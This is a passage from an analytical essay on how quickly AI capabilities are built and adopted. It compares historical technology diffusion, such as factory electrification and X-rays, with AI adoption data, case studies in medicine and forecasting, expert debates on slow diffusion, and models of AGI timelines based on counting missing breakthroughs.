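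Knowing that something is possible can make a large difference, even without knowing how it was done. Suppose a project costs $10 million and success would be worth $50 million. A company that sees a 10 per cent chance of success expects to get back $5 million, so it doesn't start. If a rival's announcement raises its estimate to 80 per cent, the expected return is $40 million and the company starts at once. The engineering is no easier, but the company now has the expectation of success that an obvious application requires.

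Fast copying supports capability closure's claim about speed. Competent teams can often build something in a few months when they have the necessary inputs and are confident it will work. Fast copying provides little evidence about whether they could have listed the application beforehand, or why nobody built it earlier.

In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method that trains a language model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer. DeepSeek later trained R1 in a similar way and released it only about four months after o1's preview. The time required to build such a model therefore can't explain most of the 30 months between STaR and o1.

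Perhaps few people expected the method to work so well at scale, or perhaps the language models of 2022 were too weak. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 16 attempts have only a 1.6 per cent chance of including a correct answer, and when every attempt fails there is nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds once in ten tries, the chance is 81 per cent. Pan and colleagues saw something like this in their arithmetic game, where a model with half a billion parameters failed to learn but one with 1.5 billion succeeded.

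Researchers could help settle this by applying DeepSeek's published recipe to a language model from 2022, using only computing power that a large company could have afforded then. If the model improved nearly as much as R1 did, companies could have built reasoning models two years before anyone released one, and the main obstacle was that they didn't expect to succeed. If it barely improved, they needed better language models first.

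## Adoption in the economy

AI companies match each other's models within months, but hospitals, factories and offices usually take much longer to start using a new technology. Studies of earlier technologies give some idea of how long, although each measures something slightly different.

### How long earlier technologies took

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. The averages for single technologies vary enormously:

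| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Fink and colleagues inferred these lags from how use grew in each country, rather than observing them directly. Growth tends to be fast at first and then slow, so a country where growth is already slowing probably started long ago. The lag ends when a country begins to adopt a technology, which can be decades before widespread use. Only 57 per cent of the country-technology pairs gave plausible and precise estimates.

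Part of the apparent speed-up comes from how the lags are measured. The 4G data end in 2023, so its measured lag cannot exceed 14 years, whereas spindles have had more than two centuries to reach the slowest countries. The starting points also differ. The lag for solar power is counted from a laboratory cell at Bell Labs, but the lag for 4G is counted from a commercial service in Norway, after engineers had done most of the work.

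Rich countries adopt technologies earlier than average. In the trend that Fink and colleagues fitted to advanced economies, the typical lag is about 23 years for a technology invented in 1900 and about 12 years for one invented in 2000. That is a more relevant baseline for AI in the United States or Europe than 41 years, though it has the same flaws.

The time companies take to copy each other's products has changed even more. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the commercial launch of a new product and the arrival of the first competitors, for 46 major products in the United States. It fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the change mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, helped by larger markets. AI companies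 continue this trend, but many competitors can enter a market long before most customers adopt the product.

In *The diffusion of new technologies*, a more recent study, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) followed technologies through job advertisements. They searched patents for phrases that did not exist before 1970 and used Wikipedia to pick out those that describe technologies. The 1,286 technologies they found, such as cloud computing and smartphones, appeared in 51 million US job advertisements between 2010 and 2019.

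Jobs connected with a new technology start in a few places, mostly Silicon Valley and northeast coast cities, and spread slowly. Their concentration across 917 urban areas fell by 18.5 per cent in the first decade. At that pace, full dispersal would take more than 50 years, but this figure is an extrapolation and partly reflects research and production jobs, which stay near the place of invention. Kalyani and colleagues found that jobs using a technology spread faster than jobs developing it. They also note that employers stop mentioning a technology once everybody has it, so the most successful ones can drop out of the data.

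### Electric motors in factories

The best-known case of slow adoption is factory electrification. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David used it as a parallel to explain why measured productivity was hardly growing in the 1980s even though offices were filling with computers.

Factories first used electric motors in the early 1880s. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Devine (1983) gives almost the same figure for 1929, 45 years after the first factory motor.

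In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the same shafts, an arrangement called group drive. They saved some fuel but had to keep the belts, the heavy walls and the crowded layout. With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so owners could build light, single-storey factories, place the machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the rest.

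It rarely paid to tear down a serviceable steam-powered factory for this. David and Wright also point to the price of electricity, which fell substantially after about 1914 as large regional power stations replaced small generators, and to rising wages after mass immigration from Europe ended. Once the new factories were built, growth in manufacturing output relative to labour and capital rose from less than 1 per cent a year over the previous three decades to more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

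Local evidence is consistent with this account. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that, between 1905 and 1926, North Carolina manufacturers that electrified became more productive than those that did not. It attributes delays in electrification partly to a lack of innovations in power transmission and finance.

Putting electric motors in factories was an obvious application, and it happened almost at once. It is less clear whether rearranging the factory was an obvious application too. In the BBC article, Tim Harford suggests that owners may have struggled to imagine a factory without a central shaft. If so, the biggest gains from the electric motor depended on a further idea about buildings and work, not on a better motor.

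A technology's early share can be a misleading guide to how fast it is spreading. In 1900, factories had about one unit of electric power for every 19 from other sources. By 1919 the ratio was about one to one, and by 1929 it was four to one. The ratio doubled every four and a half to five years throughout, so electrification was already spreading at close to its later pace when its small share still made it look like a failure.

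### X-rays and wheeled suitcases

X-rays, by contrast, were put to use within weeks of becoming public. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them on 8 November 1895, and a Vienna newspaper broke the news on 5 January 1896. According to *Rectification*, Arthur Wright took the first documented deliberate X-ray in the United States at Yale on 27 January. *Medical Journalism in the West of England 1883-1970* dates the first British account of their practical use in surgery to 22 February, seven weeks after the news broke. *Medical Imaging* counts 1,044 scientific articles on X-rays published within a year.

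Many physics laboratories could start taking X-ray photographs without waiting for equipment. Cattell explained in *Roentgen's Discovery* (1896) that the method needed only a high-voltage coil, a glass vacuum tube and a photographic plate, which these laboratories already had. A book review from May 1896, reprinted in *Wisdom from the past* (1971), commented on the speed of development, saying that an invention that would once have needed years was now "often matured in as many months".

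In April 1896 the dentist Frank Sage gave a talk, published as *The X-Rays in Dentistry*, that included something like a list of the obvious applications at the time. He noted that nearly all the early suggestions concerned surgery, with a few exceptions such as testing metal castings. He expected X-rays to help surgeons examine fractures, objects lodged in the body, abscesses and tumours.

Sage was right about fractures and lodged objects, because bone and metal block X-rays while flesh mostly lets them through. Tumours and abscesses were much harder, since they often look like the flesh around them. Doctors could see some of them once they learned to give patients substances that block X-rays. But brain tumours usually stayed hidden until the CT scanner, which computes an image from X-rays taken at many angles and was first used on a patient in 1971. An informed person writing five months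 after the discovery thus listed some uses that arrived within weeks and at least one that needed another breakthrough 75 years later.

The wheeled suitcase needed no breakthrough. Wheels are thousands of years old, and suitcases were common by the early 20th century, but Bernard Sadow did not apply for the patent on his wheeled suitcase until 1970. The South China Morning Post found an earlier patent, filed by Arthur Browning in 1969, and decades of other designs that seem not to have caught on.

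Wheels became much more valuable when large airports replaced railway stations full of porters. Sadow's patent mentions that porters used to handle luggage, and Smithsonian Magazine notes that a long flight can involve half a mile of walking, which travellers by car never had to do. Pride may also have slowed adoption. According to Hagley's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase*, manufacturers sold wheeled luggage to women as something they could manage by themselves, and it became universal only after the pilot Robert Plath, whose patent dates from 1991, put the wheels on the short side, added a telescoping handle and made it look manly.

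Any physicist in January 1896 would have expected an X-ray to show a broken bone, and any engineer in 1900 would have expected wheels to work on a suitcase, so both applications were obvious in that sense. But surgeons badly wanted to see inside the body, while a traveller with a porter had little use for wheels. People who list obvious applications can therefore be right about what will work but badly wrong about when it will be adopted, unless they also ask who needs each application and how much.

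The U.S. Patent Office granted Sadow's patent in 1972, so at least one examiner thought that the design was not obvious.

### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI use in the United States range from a few per cent to more than half, mostly because they count different things.

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asked a large sample of firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they had, and by August 2025 the figure was 9.7 per cent. Late that year the bureau broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping. The figure then rose to about 17 per cent, mostly because of the new wording.

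*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a survey of individuals by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). By August 2025 the share had reached 55 per cent, and 37 per cent of workers used it in their jobs. But only 5.7 per cent of all working hours involved it. If these workers work the same hours as everyone else on average, they use AI for about 15 per cent of their working time, or six hours in a 40-hour week.

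The Anthropic Economic Index uses a program to match a sample of conversations with the company's Claude models to the tasks in a US government list of occupations. The first report, in February 2025, found that in 36 per cent of occupations, Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks. A January 2026 report, which combined several samples, raised this to 49 per cent.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Result |
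|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | August 2025 | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 9.7% |
| Census Bureau | Late 2025 | Firms using AI in any business function | About 17% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | August 2025 | Adults under 65 using generative AI for anything | 55% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | August 2025 | Workers using it in their jobs | 37% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | August 2025 | Working hours that involve it | 5.7% |
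| Anthropic Economic Index | January 2026 | Occupations with Claude use in at least a quarter of tasks | 49% |

Surveys of firms and surveys of workers give different adoption rates even if everybody answers truthfully, because most firms are tiny but most workers work for larger ones. If 90 firms have five employees each and ten have 200 each, and five firms of each size use AI, then 10 per cent of firms use it but 42 per cent of workers have an employer that does. Many employees also use a chatbot without telling their employer, so they count as users in the survey of individuals while their employer truthfully reports no use.

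The Anthropic figure is the furthest from measuring adoption. If a few thousand people, some of them perhaps students, ask Claude about contracts, that task counts as one where AI is in use, even if most lawyers have never tried it. The index is a better guide to which kinds of work people think are worth trying with AI than to how many people have changed the way they work.

By one comparison, AI is spreading unusually fast. Three years after its first mass-market product, generative AI had reached 55 per cent of adults, compared with 30 per cent for the internet and 20 per cent for the personal computer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that an earlier version of this comparison ignored how much people use the technology, and that a computer in the 1980s was a major purchase while a chatbot can be free. They are right,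 but the low price is also a reason to expect AI to spread faster. A chatbot runs on phones and laptops that people already own, so its complementary inputs were mostly in place at launch.

In the census series, the ratio of firms using AI in production to firms not using it doubled about every 15 months between September 2023 and August 2025. If that pace continued, half of firms would use AI in production by late 2029. The ratio grew roughly three to four times as fast as the ratio of electric to other power did in factories, but the threshold for AI is much lower. A firm counts as a user after a single use in two weeks, whereas the factory figures measured how much of the work electric motors did.

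### More code than software

AI should spread most easily in programming, because programmers already work on computers, their errors are usually reversible, and much of their work can be checked automatically. Two studies from 2026 measured AI's effect on programmers' output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and developers did not later undo a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra changes were not simply careless. But developers could also have raised the count by splitting one change into two, so the result doesn't prove that the firm's customers got twice as much useful software.

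Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). A 180 per cent rise in coding for a 30 per cent rise in releases means that each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

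Some of the extra activity may have gone into better software, or into experiments that nobody released. But programmers also have to decide what to build, review each other's changes, test the result and persuade people to use it. If coding takes 40 per cent of the time needed for a release, doing it instantly would raise the number of releases by at most 67 per cent unless the other work also got faster.

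Developers very quickly adopted AI for writing code, an obvious application, but faster coding does not automatically give users more or better software. The situation resembles that of a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shaft.

### Three applications followed from the start

Surveys of general AI use can't show what is delaying a particular application. Retinal screening, hurricane forecasting and drug discovery all had capable teams and plenty of money, but each was delayed at a different stage.

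Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and cause blindness, which treatment can often prevent if doctors notice the damage early. In December 2016, Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a convolutional network, trained on about 128,000 photographs of retinas, that detected this damage about as well as eye specialists. This was an obvious application of AlexNet, and the first demonstration came four years after AlexNet itself.

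A working product followed quickly. In April 2018 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration authorised another company's system, IDx-DR, which determines without a specialist whether a patient needs referral. In a trial of 900 patients at ordinary clinics, it detected 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease.

Progress then slowed sharply. US doctors had no specific billing code for such tests until 2021, and clinics had to buy cameras, train staff to use them and arrange appointments for patients who tested positive. Kevin Wu and colleagues later searched a large database of American insurance claims and found 15,097 for AI retinal screening up to June 2023, or about one for every 2,000 Americans with a diabetes diagnosis. The database does not cover everybody, but the true number would have to be hundreds of times higher for use to be widespread.

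Some of the obstacles were technical. When Emma Beede and colleagues observed Google's system in clinics in Thailand, it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to judge, partly because nurses took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough. Google could have trained a network to handle poorer images, or the clinics could have found darker rooms, so the delay was due partly to the model and partly to the clinics.

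Hurricane forecasting went much more smoothly. In December 2022 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It predicted the paths of tropical storms better than the leading conventional model. But it predicted their strength poorly, because its training data averaged the weather over squares roughly 28 kilometres wide, which understated the strongest winds near a storm's centre. DeepMind also trained its later model on records of nearly 5,000 individual storms.

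The U.S. National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, two and a half years after the first demonstration. According to the news agency AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), DeepMind's latest model, published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and the center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) reports that up to 6 September the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days, and had predicted their strength about as well.

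Forecasters at the center had always compared several models before issuing a forecast, so adding one more required no reorganisation. They also find out within days whether a forecast was right, and can ignore a model that does badly. The main thing missing was data on storm strength, which weather agencies had already collected.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein it acts on and to design the molecule. This work took about 18 months and was finished in early 2021. In a 71-patient trial published in June 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Because the trial was small, chance could explain much of the difference.

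On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approval. The company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), describes it as the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The whole project would then have taken about 11 years, or nine and a half if the AI-assisted design had been instantaneous.

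| Application | First demonstration | Working product | Widespread use | What the longest wait was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening | 2016 | 2018 | Not in the US by 2023 | Payment, cameras, changes in clinics |
| Hurricane forecasting | 2022 | 2025 | In use at the US national center since 2025 | Data on storm strength |
| Rentosertib | 2025, in a small trial | 2029 at the earliest | – | Trials in patients |

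### The dispute over slow adoption

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether these delays are typical, and about what causes them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations and institutions determine how quickly AI is adopted. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in methods, the development of applications, and adoption. They argue that adoption takes decades because people have to change their habits, firms have to reorganise and regulators have to write rules. They expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

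By November 2026 they described AI as transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, they still argued that the pace of its effects would depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also saw a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That is a concession to the other side of the dispute, because poor performance on open-ended work is a limit of the models.

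The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes that other side. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that large companies were holding back because of language models' shortcomings, not because their managers were stodgy. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get the models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. He thought the main problem was that a model doesn't improve with practice. A human editor gradually learns what Patel and his audience like, but a model forgets everything at the end of a session.

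Patel was partly answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had told him that white-collar jobs would probably be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped. Bricken argued that companies could collect enough data on each task and train existing kinds of model on it. This is capability closure applied to office work, with a lag of up to five years. Patel replied that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because most jobs require people to learn as they work.

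In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image classification problem. Patel accepted that somebody could train a network for it, but her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and it would not be worth building a new training process for every such task in every laboratory. On this view, each task is an obvious application, but there are so many, each with so few users, that nobody will ever automate them all.

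In reply to the June essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that ordinary additional training would probably solve Patel's transcript problem, but that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy-to-use feature. If Greenblatt is right, one of Patel's main examples of a missing ability is a product that engineers have not yet built. Greenblatt also thought that something other than an inability to learn on the job held models back on most useful tasks.

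In December, Patel called the idea of slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He borrowed an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants can join an economy immediately if new things take so long to integrate. Patel argued that an AI truly like a human worker would be even easier to hire, since it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself.

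The comparison supports Patel's argument less than it seems to. An immigrant programmer joins a company whose offices, contracts, training and managers are already set up for human employees. Skilled immigrants do have to wait where the law requires a licence. For example, foreign doctors, however good, have generally had to repeat years of hospital training to practise in the United States.

Patel also noted that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $20 billion in 2025, so the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. However, revenue depends on price as well as usefulness. When rivals can match a model within months, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it, and customers keep most of the benefit. Low revenue is therefore some evidence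 of limited ability, but weaker evidence than Patel suggests.

Ajeya Cotra has a third view, based on the idea that skills might transfer between tasks. In her exchange with Narayanan in Asterisk, she suggested that current models might lack only one or two key abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. If models gained those abilities from games, code and simulations, they might need only, say, 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of ten million.

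Narayanan agreed that this would count against his position. He said he would find it very convincing if somebody developed a real-world skill, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, mostly in a laboratory. He also argued that the consequences of errors explain much of the pattern so far. A research report written by an AI tool is useful even with some mistakes, because the reader can correct them, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake has already spent the money.

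Each view fits some of the evidence. Retinal screening is the strongest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, because regulators had approved a working product years before many patients benefited from it. The coding studies mostly support them too, since developers adopted the tools quickly but the gain shrank at each later stage. But Patel could answer that a model as capable as a human colleague would also review the code, test it and decide what to build. On this view, the bottleneck exists only because the model can't do those jobs well enough.

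The history of AI agents supports Patel's view. Even the best agents of 2023 failed most ordinary web tasks in tests, so conservative managers and slow regulators aren't needed to explain why firms weren't using them. The hurricane center also fits his view reasonably well, because it is a cautious public institution and still began using AI models within a few years of their becoming good enough.

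Cotra's view has the least evidence from real use, although general-purpose models that can suddenly tie knots with a robot's arms look like an example of the transfer she described. They would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published how much robot data it used in training. Self-driving cars are evidence against her view, because companies needed millions of miles on real roads. Transfer would also have done little for rentosertib unless regulators accepted an AI's predictions in place of trials.

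The timing of adoption could help distinguish Patel's explanation from Narayanan and Kapoor's. A new model reaches thousands of firms on the same day, while firms reorganise at different times. If missing abilities are the main obstacle, use of AI for a job should jump soon after the release of a model that can do it. If slow reorganisation is the main obstacle, use should continue to climb between releases, and firms that have reorganised should get much more from the same model than firms that have not. AI companies can check this for each job with their usage records.

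Patel has also made a forecast that could test his explanation. In June 2025 he put even odds on an AI being able, by 2028, to do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing invoices by email. Small businesses have few layers of approval and strongly dislike paperwork, so they should adopt such a tool quickly. If a model can do the job reliably and most of them still aren't using one three years later, that will count against Patel's explanation.

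## What the claim implies for AI timelines

Unlike Patel's tax forecast, which concerns a single job, forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) concern nearly all jobs. Many forecasters think AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet. If capability closure is true, the wait for AGI is the time researchers take to make the missing breakthroughs plus the closure lag, which is the time engineers then take to build what the last breakthrough makes obvious.

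### Counting breakthroughs

Suppose k breakthroughs are missing and they arrive one at a time, with an average gap of g years. The average wait for all of them is then kg years. If a breakthrough is equally likely in any month, however long ago the last one came, the standard deviation of each gap is also g. The variances of independent gaps add, so the standard deviation of the whole wait is g√k. With three breakthroughs missing and an average gap of five years, the average wait is 15 years, with a standard deviation of about 8.7 years.

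A closure lag of one year raises the average to 16 years if researchers can look for the next breakthrough while engineers are still applying the last one. If each breakthrough depends on applications of the one before, such as better chips or software, the lag counts three times and the average becomes 18 years. Either way, a short lag matters much less than the number of missing breakthroughs, which is unknown.

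Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) suggested handling this by averaging over several values of k, then adjusting for how many people do original AI research. The table averages over three equally likely values, with a five-year average gap and no closure lag.

| Missing breakthroughs | All made within 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 76% | 99% |
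| 10 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 28% |
| Unknown: 1, 3 or 10 | 24% | 40% | 58% | 76% |

A forecaster who doesn't know k should therefore take both an early arrival and a very late one seriously. If ten years pass without AGI, the probability that only one breakthrough was missing falls from 33 to 7 per cent, and the probability that ten were missing rises to 55 per cent. TsviBT's estimates from 2023 have a similar spread, with a 3 to 10 per cent chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years, a median of about 2075, and a long tail after that.

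Other methods don't count missing ideas. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains Tom Davidson's model, which treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. His central estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. If AGI instead depended on three missing breakthroughs that arrived five years apart on average, the chance of reaching it within 16 years would be 62 per cent. The average gap would have to be about 16 years to reduce that chance to 8 per cent.

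Forecasts based on computing power are older. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, treated better algorithms as equivalent to extra computation, and reached a median date of 2050. Her method doesn't allow for the possibility that AGI requires an idea that no amount of computation can replace, which is what worries people who count breakthroughs.

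### Steps or a smooth curve

Under capability closure, AI should advance in steps if the closure lag is short compared with the time between breakthroughs. Suppose equally large breakthroughs arrive every five years, and the applications of each appear at random, after an average wait of one year. Applications would then arrive about 150 times as fast just after a breakthrough as just before the next one. With an average wait of ten years, they would arrive only 1.6 times as fast, because engineers would still be working through several earlier breakthroughs.

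The same history can therefore look like a series of jumps when measured by first demonstrations and like steady progress when measured by widespread use. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, AI has "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month", despite wild swings in opinion. That is consistent with capability closure with a long lag, but also with a steady supply of small breakthroughs and no large ones.

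Even with the reasoning models that followed o1, progress didn't clearly speed up on every measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from around the time these models arrived. On the fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted the data best. Several things also changed within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so it isn't clear how many breakthroughs to count.

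### How large is a breakthrough?

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, listed the major technical insights in AI so far, meaning advances in understanding that let a system do more without using more resources. In its interactive model, the user guesses what share of all the necessary insights people have already found, and the model calculates from this history how long the rest will take.

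The forecast depends mostly on the guess about what fraction of the insights has already been found. If research has taken 70 years to find a fraction f of them, and the rest arrive at the same average rate, the remaining time is 70(1 − f)/f years. That is about 8 years if 90 per cent have been found and 70 years if half have. The length of the list cancels out, so a more careful history of AI would not improve the forecast much.

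A list of insights can also miss much of what drives progress, because few people would include improvements to data, such as filtering web pages more carefully. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using every combination of the published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The models were tiny by current standards and the tests were easy, so the ratio may differ for leading models.

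Cameron Berg proposes a more flexible count in *Question 5*. The forecaster estimates how many paradigm-shifting discoveries are still needed (past examples might be deep learning and the transformer), how long the next will take, and whether each will affect the speed of the following one. Discoveries could come faster over time, as moves do in sudoku when the grid fills, or get harder, as moves do in chess after the opening. Berg's imaginary forecaster, Bob, thinks that two breakthroughs are needed, that the first is less than three years away and that the gaps will shrink. He therefore expects AGI in less than nine years, allowing less than three years for each breakthrough and for the step from the last one to AGI.

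Capability closure would change Bob's third gap. If AGI is an obvious application of the second breakthrough, only the closure lag separates the two. With a one-year lag, the limit is seven years instead of nine. If AGI isn't an obvious application, Bob should have counted a third breakthrough.

A commenter on the post gave a counterexample called "Zeno's breakthrough". The first discovery comes after one year and provides one unit of the knowledge needed for AGI. The next comes half a year later and provides half a unit, the next a third of a year later with a quarter of a unit, and so on. The discoveries come faster and faster, but the knowledge gained per year falls from 1 unit to 0.75, then 0.5, then 0.31. The total never reaches two units, so AGI never arrives if it needs three.

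Someone who counts only discoveries of at least a sixteenth of a unit would see five breakthroughs at ever shorter intervals and then no more. Or they could lower the threshold and extend the trend. Berg replied that such small steps hardly deserve the name, but the commenter's point was that people will be tempted to keep using it, especially if each discovery is only 1 per cent smaller than the last. (In that version progress really does speed up for about the first hundred discoveries, which makes the later slowdown even harder to foresee.)

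The threshold also affects forecasts that are otherwise reasonable. Suppose one forecaster counts only discoveries as important as the transformer, thinks three are missing and expects one every ten years. Another also counts smaller advances, thinks 15 are missing and expects one every two years. Both forecasts average 30 years, but the standard deviation is 17 years for the first and less than 8 for the second. The second forecaster looks much more certain without knowing anything more. Combining the first forecaster's count with the second's interval would be a worse mistake, since it gives an average of only six years.

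Greenblatt raised a related doubt in a discussion with people who expected AGI to need breakthroughs. He agreed that fully automating AI research would probably take qualitatively new components, but he wasn't sure these would look like much more of a breakthrough than putting a language model in an agent loop, which took a few lines of code. If he is right, k may be large while g is only a few months, and the need for breakthroughs is a weak reason to expect a long wait.

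### Are today's ideas enough?

TsviBT objects to a common argument that AGI must be close because nobody can see what is still blocking it. A bridge doesn't stay up just because nobody has noticed a reason for it to fall. Engineers can trust a new design without checking everything if they have built many similar ones, and farmers can breed better cattle without understanding genetics because evolution has already produced a working animal for them to improve. Nobody has built an AGI, so there are no comparable past successes to rely on.

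Some people answer that thousands of researchers are trying, so somebody will find whatever is missing. TsviBT calls this an accounting mistake when people use it to show that the ideas already exist, because they are counting future discoveries as present knowledge. He is also wary of claims that AI needs only one more thing, such as self-play. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, but children's self-play is much richer, and one successful form of a method may have little of the method's full power.

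The argument assumes that AGI is already within reach of routine work, but capability closure doesn't establish whether it is.

Abram Demski, who took the other side in the dialogue with Tsvi, thinks the set may be large enough. He builds on the idea of a "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from combining things people already know. A language model can absorb most of what people have written and combine it step by step. If it could reach the whole deductive closure, it would answer questions better than any human expert, and Demski thinks this could already be quite dangerous. He adds an "inductive closure", which also includes general rules that a model can infer from examples. For example, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's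 code.

Tsvi thinks that current systems lack a child's ability to originate concepts, such as working out what a chair is before learning the word. Mateusz, who listened to Tsvi's debate with Demski, compared Demski's replies to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a fix for every shortcoming Tsvi named, but there would always be others that nobody had thought of. Demski answered that AI developers can keep trying fixes for as long as they like, since a failed attempt loses them only time and money. He added that they don't need to fix every shortcoming themselves, because a model good enough at AI research could take over the work.

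Demski admitted in 2025 that models made basic mistakes when he asked for anything slightly unlike a textbook, and that their proofs often assumed what they were meant to prove. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 have largely removed that worry, and they are what one would expect from a system exploring a deductive closure. Tsvi, however, asked for new concepts that mathematicians find interesting, and many of the proofs seem to rely on known techniques, so they are weaker evidence against Tsvi's position.

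A closure can also contain things that arrive far too late to matter. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that even GPT-3, given a few person-years of engineering and computers that never broke down, could eventually improve itself without limit, though he thought it might take billions of years.

### A pessimistic forecast, checked

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that none of the known ways of improving AI would lead to AGI, and that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. Ruthenis also thought that few insights were missing. This is a version of capability closure in which the closure is small. Many of the predictions are specific enough to check.

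| Prediction in early 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger models will bring subtle improvements, nothing that changes the paradigm | Probably wrong, though companies changed data and training as well as size |
| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond tasks with easy checking | Partly right: open-ended work still lags behind |
| Elaborate software around a model adds almost nothing | Wrong for ARC-AGI-3, where it raised one model's score from 13 to 95 per cent |
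| Reports of AI innovating by itself will turn out misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Longer reasoning will probably not solve mathematics | Not solved, but models have settled many famous problems |
| By the 2030s AI will be a useful tool, not an autonomous engineer | Too early to score |

Ruthenis sensibly allowed that if mathematics were solved, the consequences would be hard to estimate and the other predictions might fail. That exception now more or less applies.

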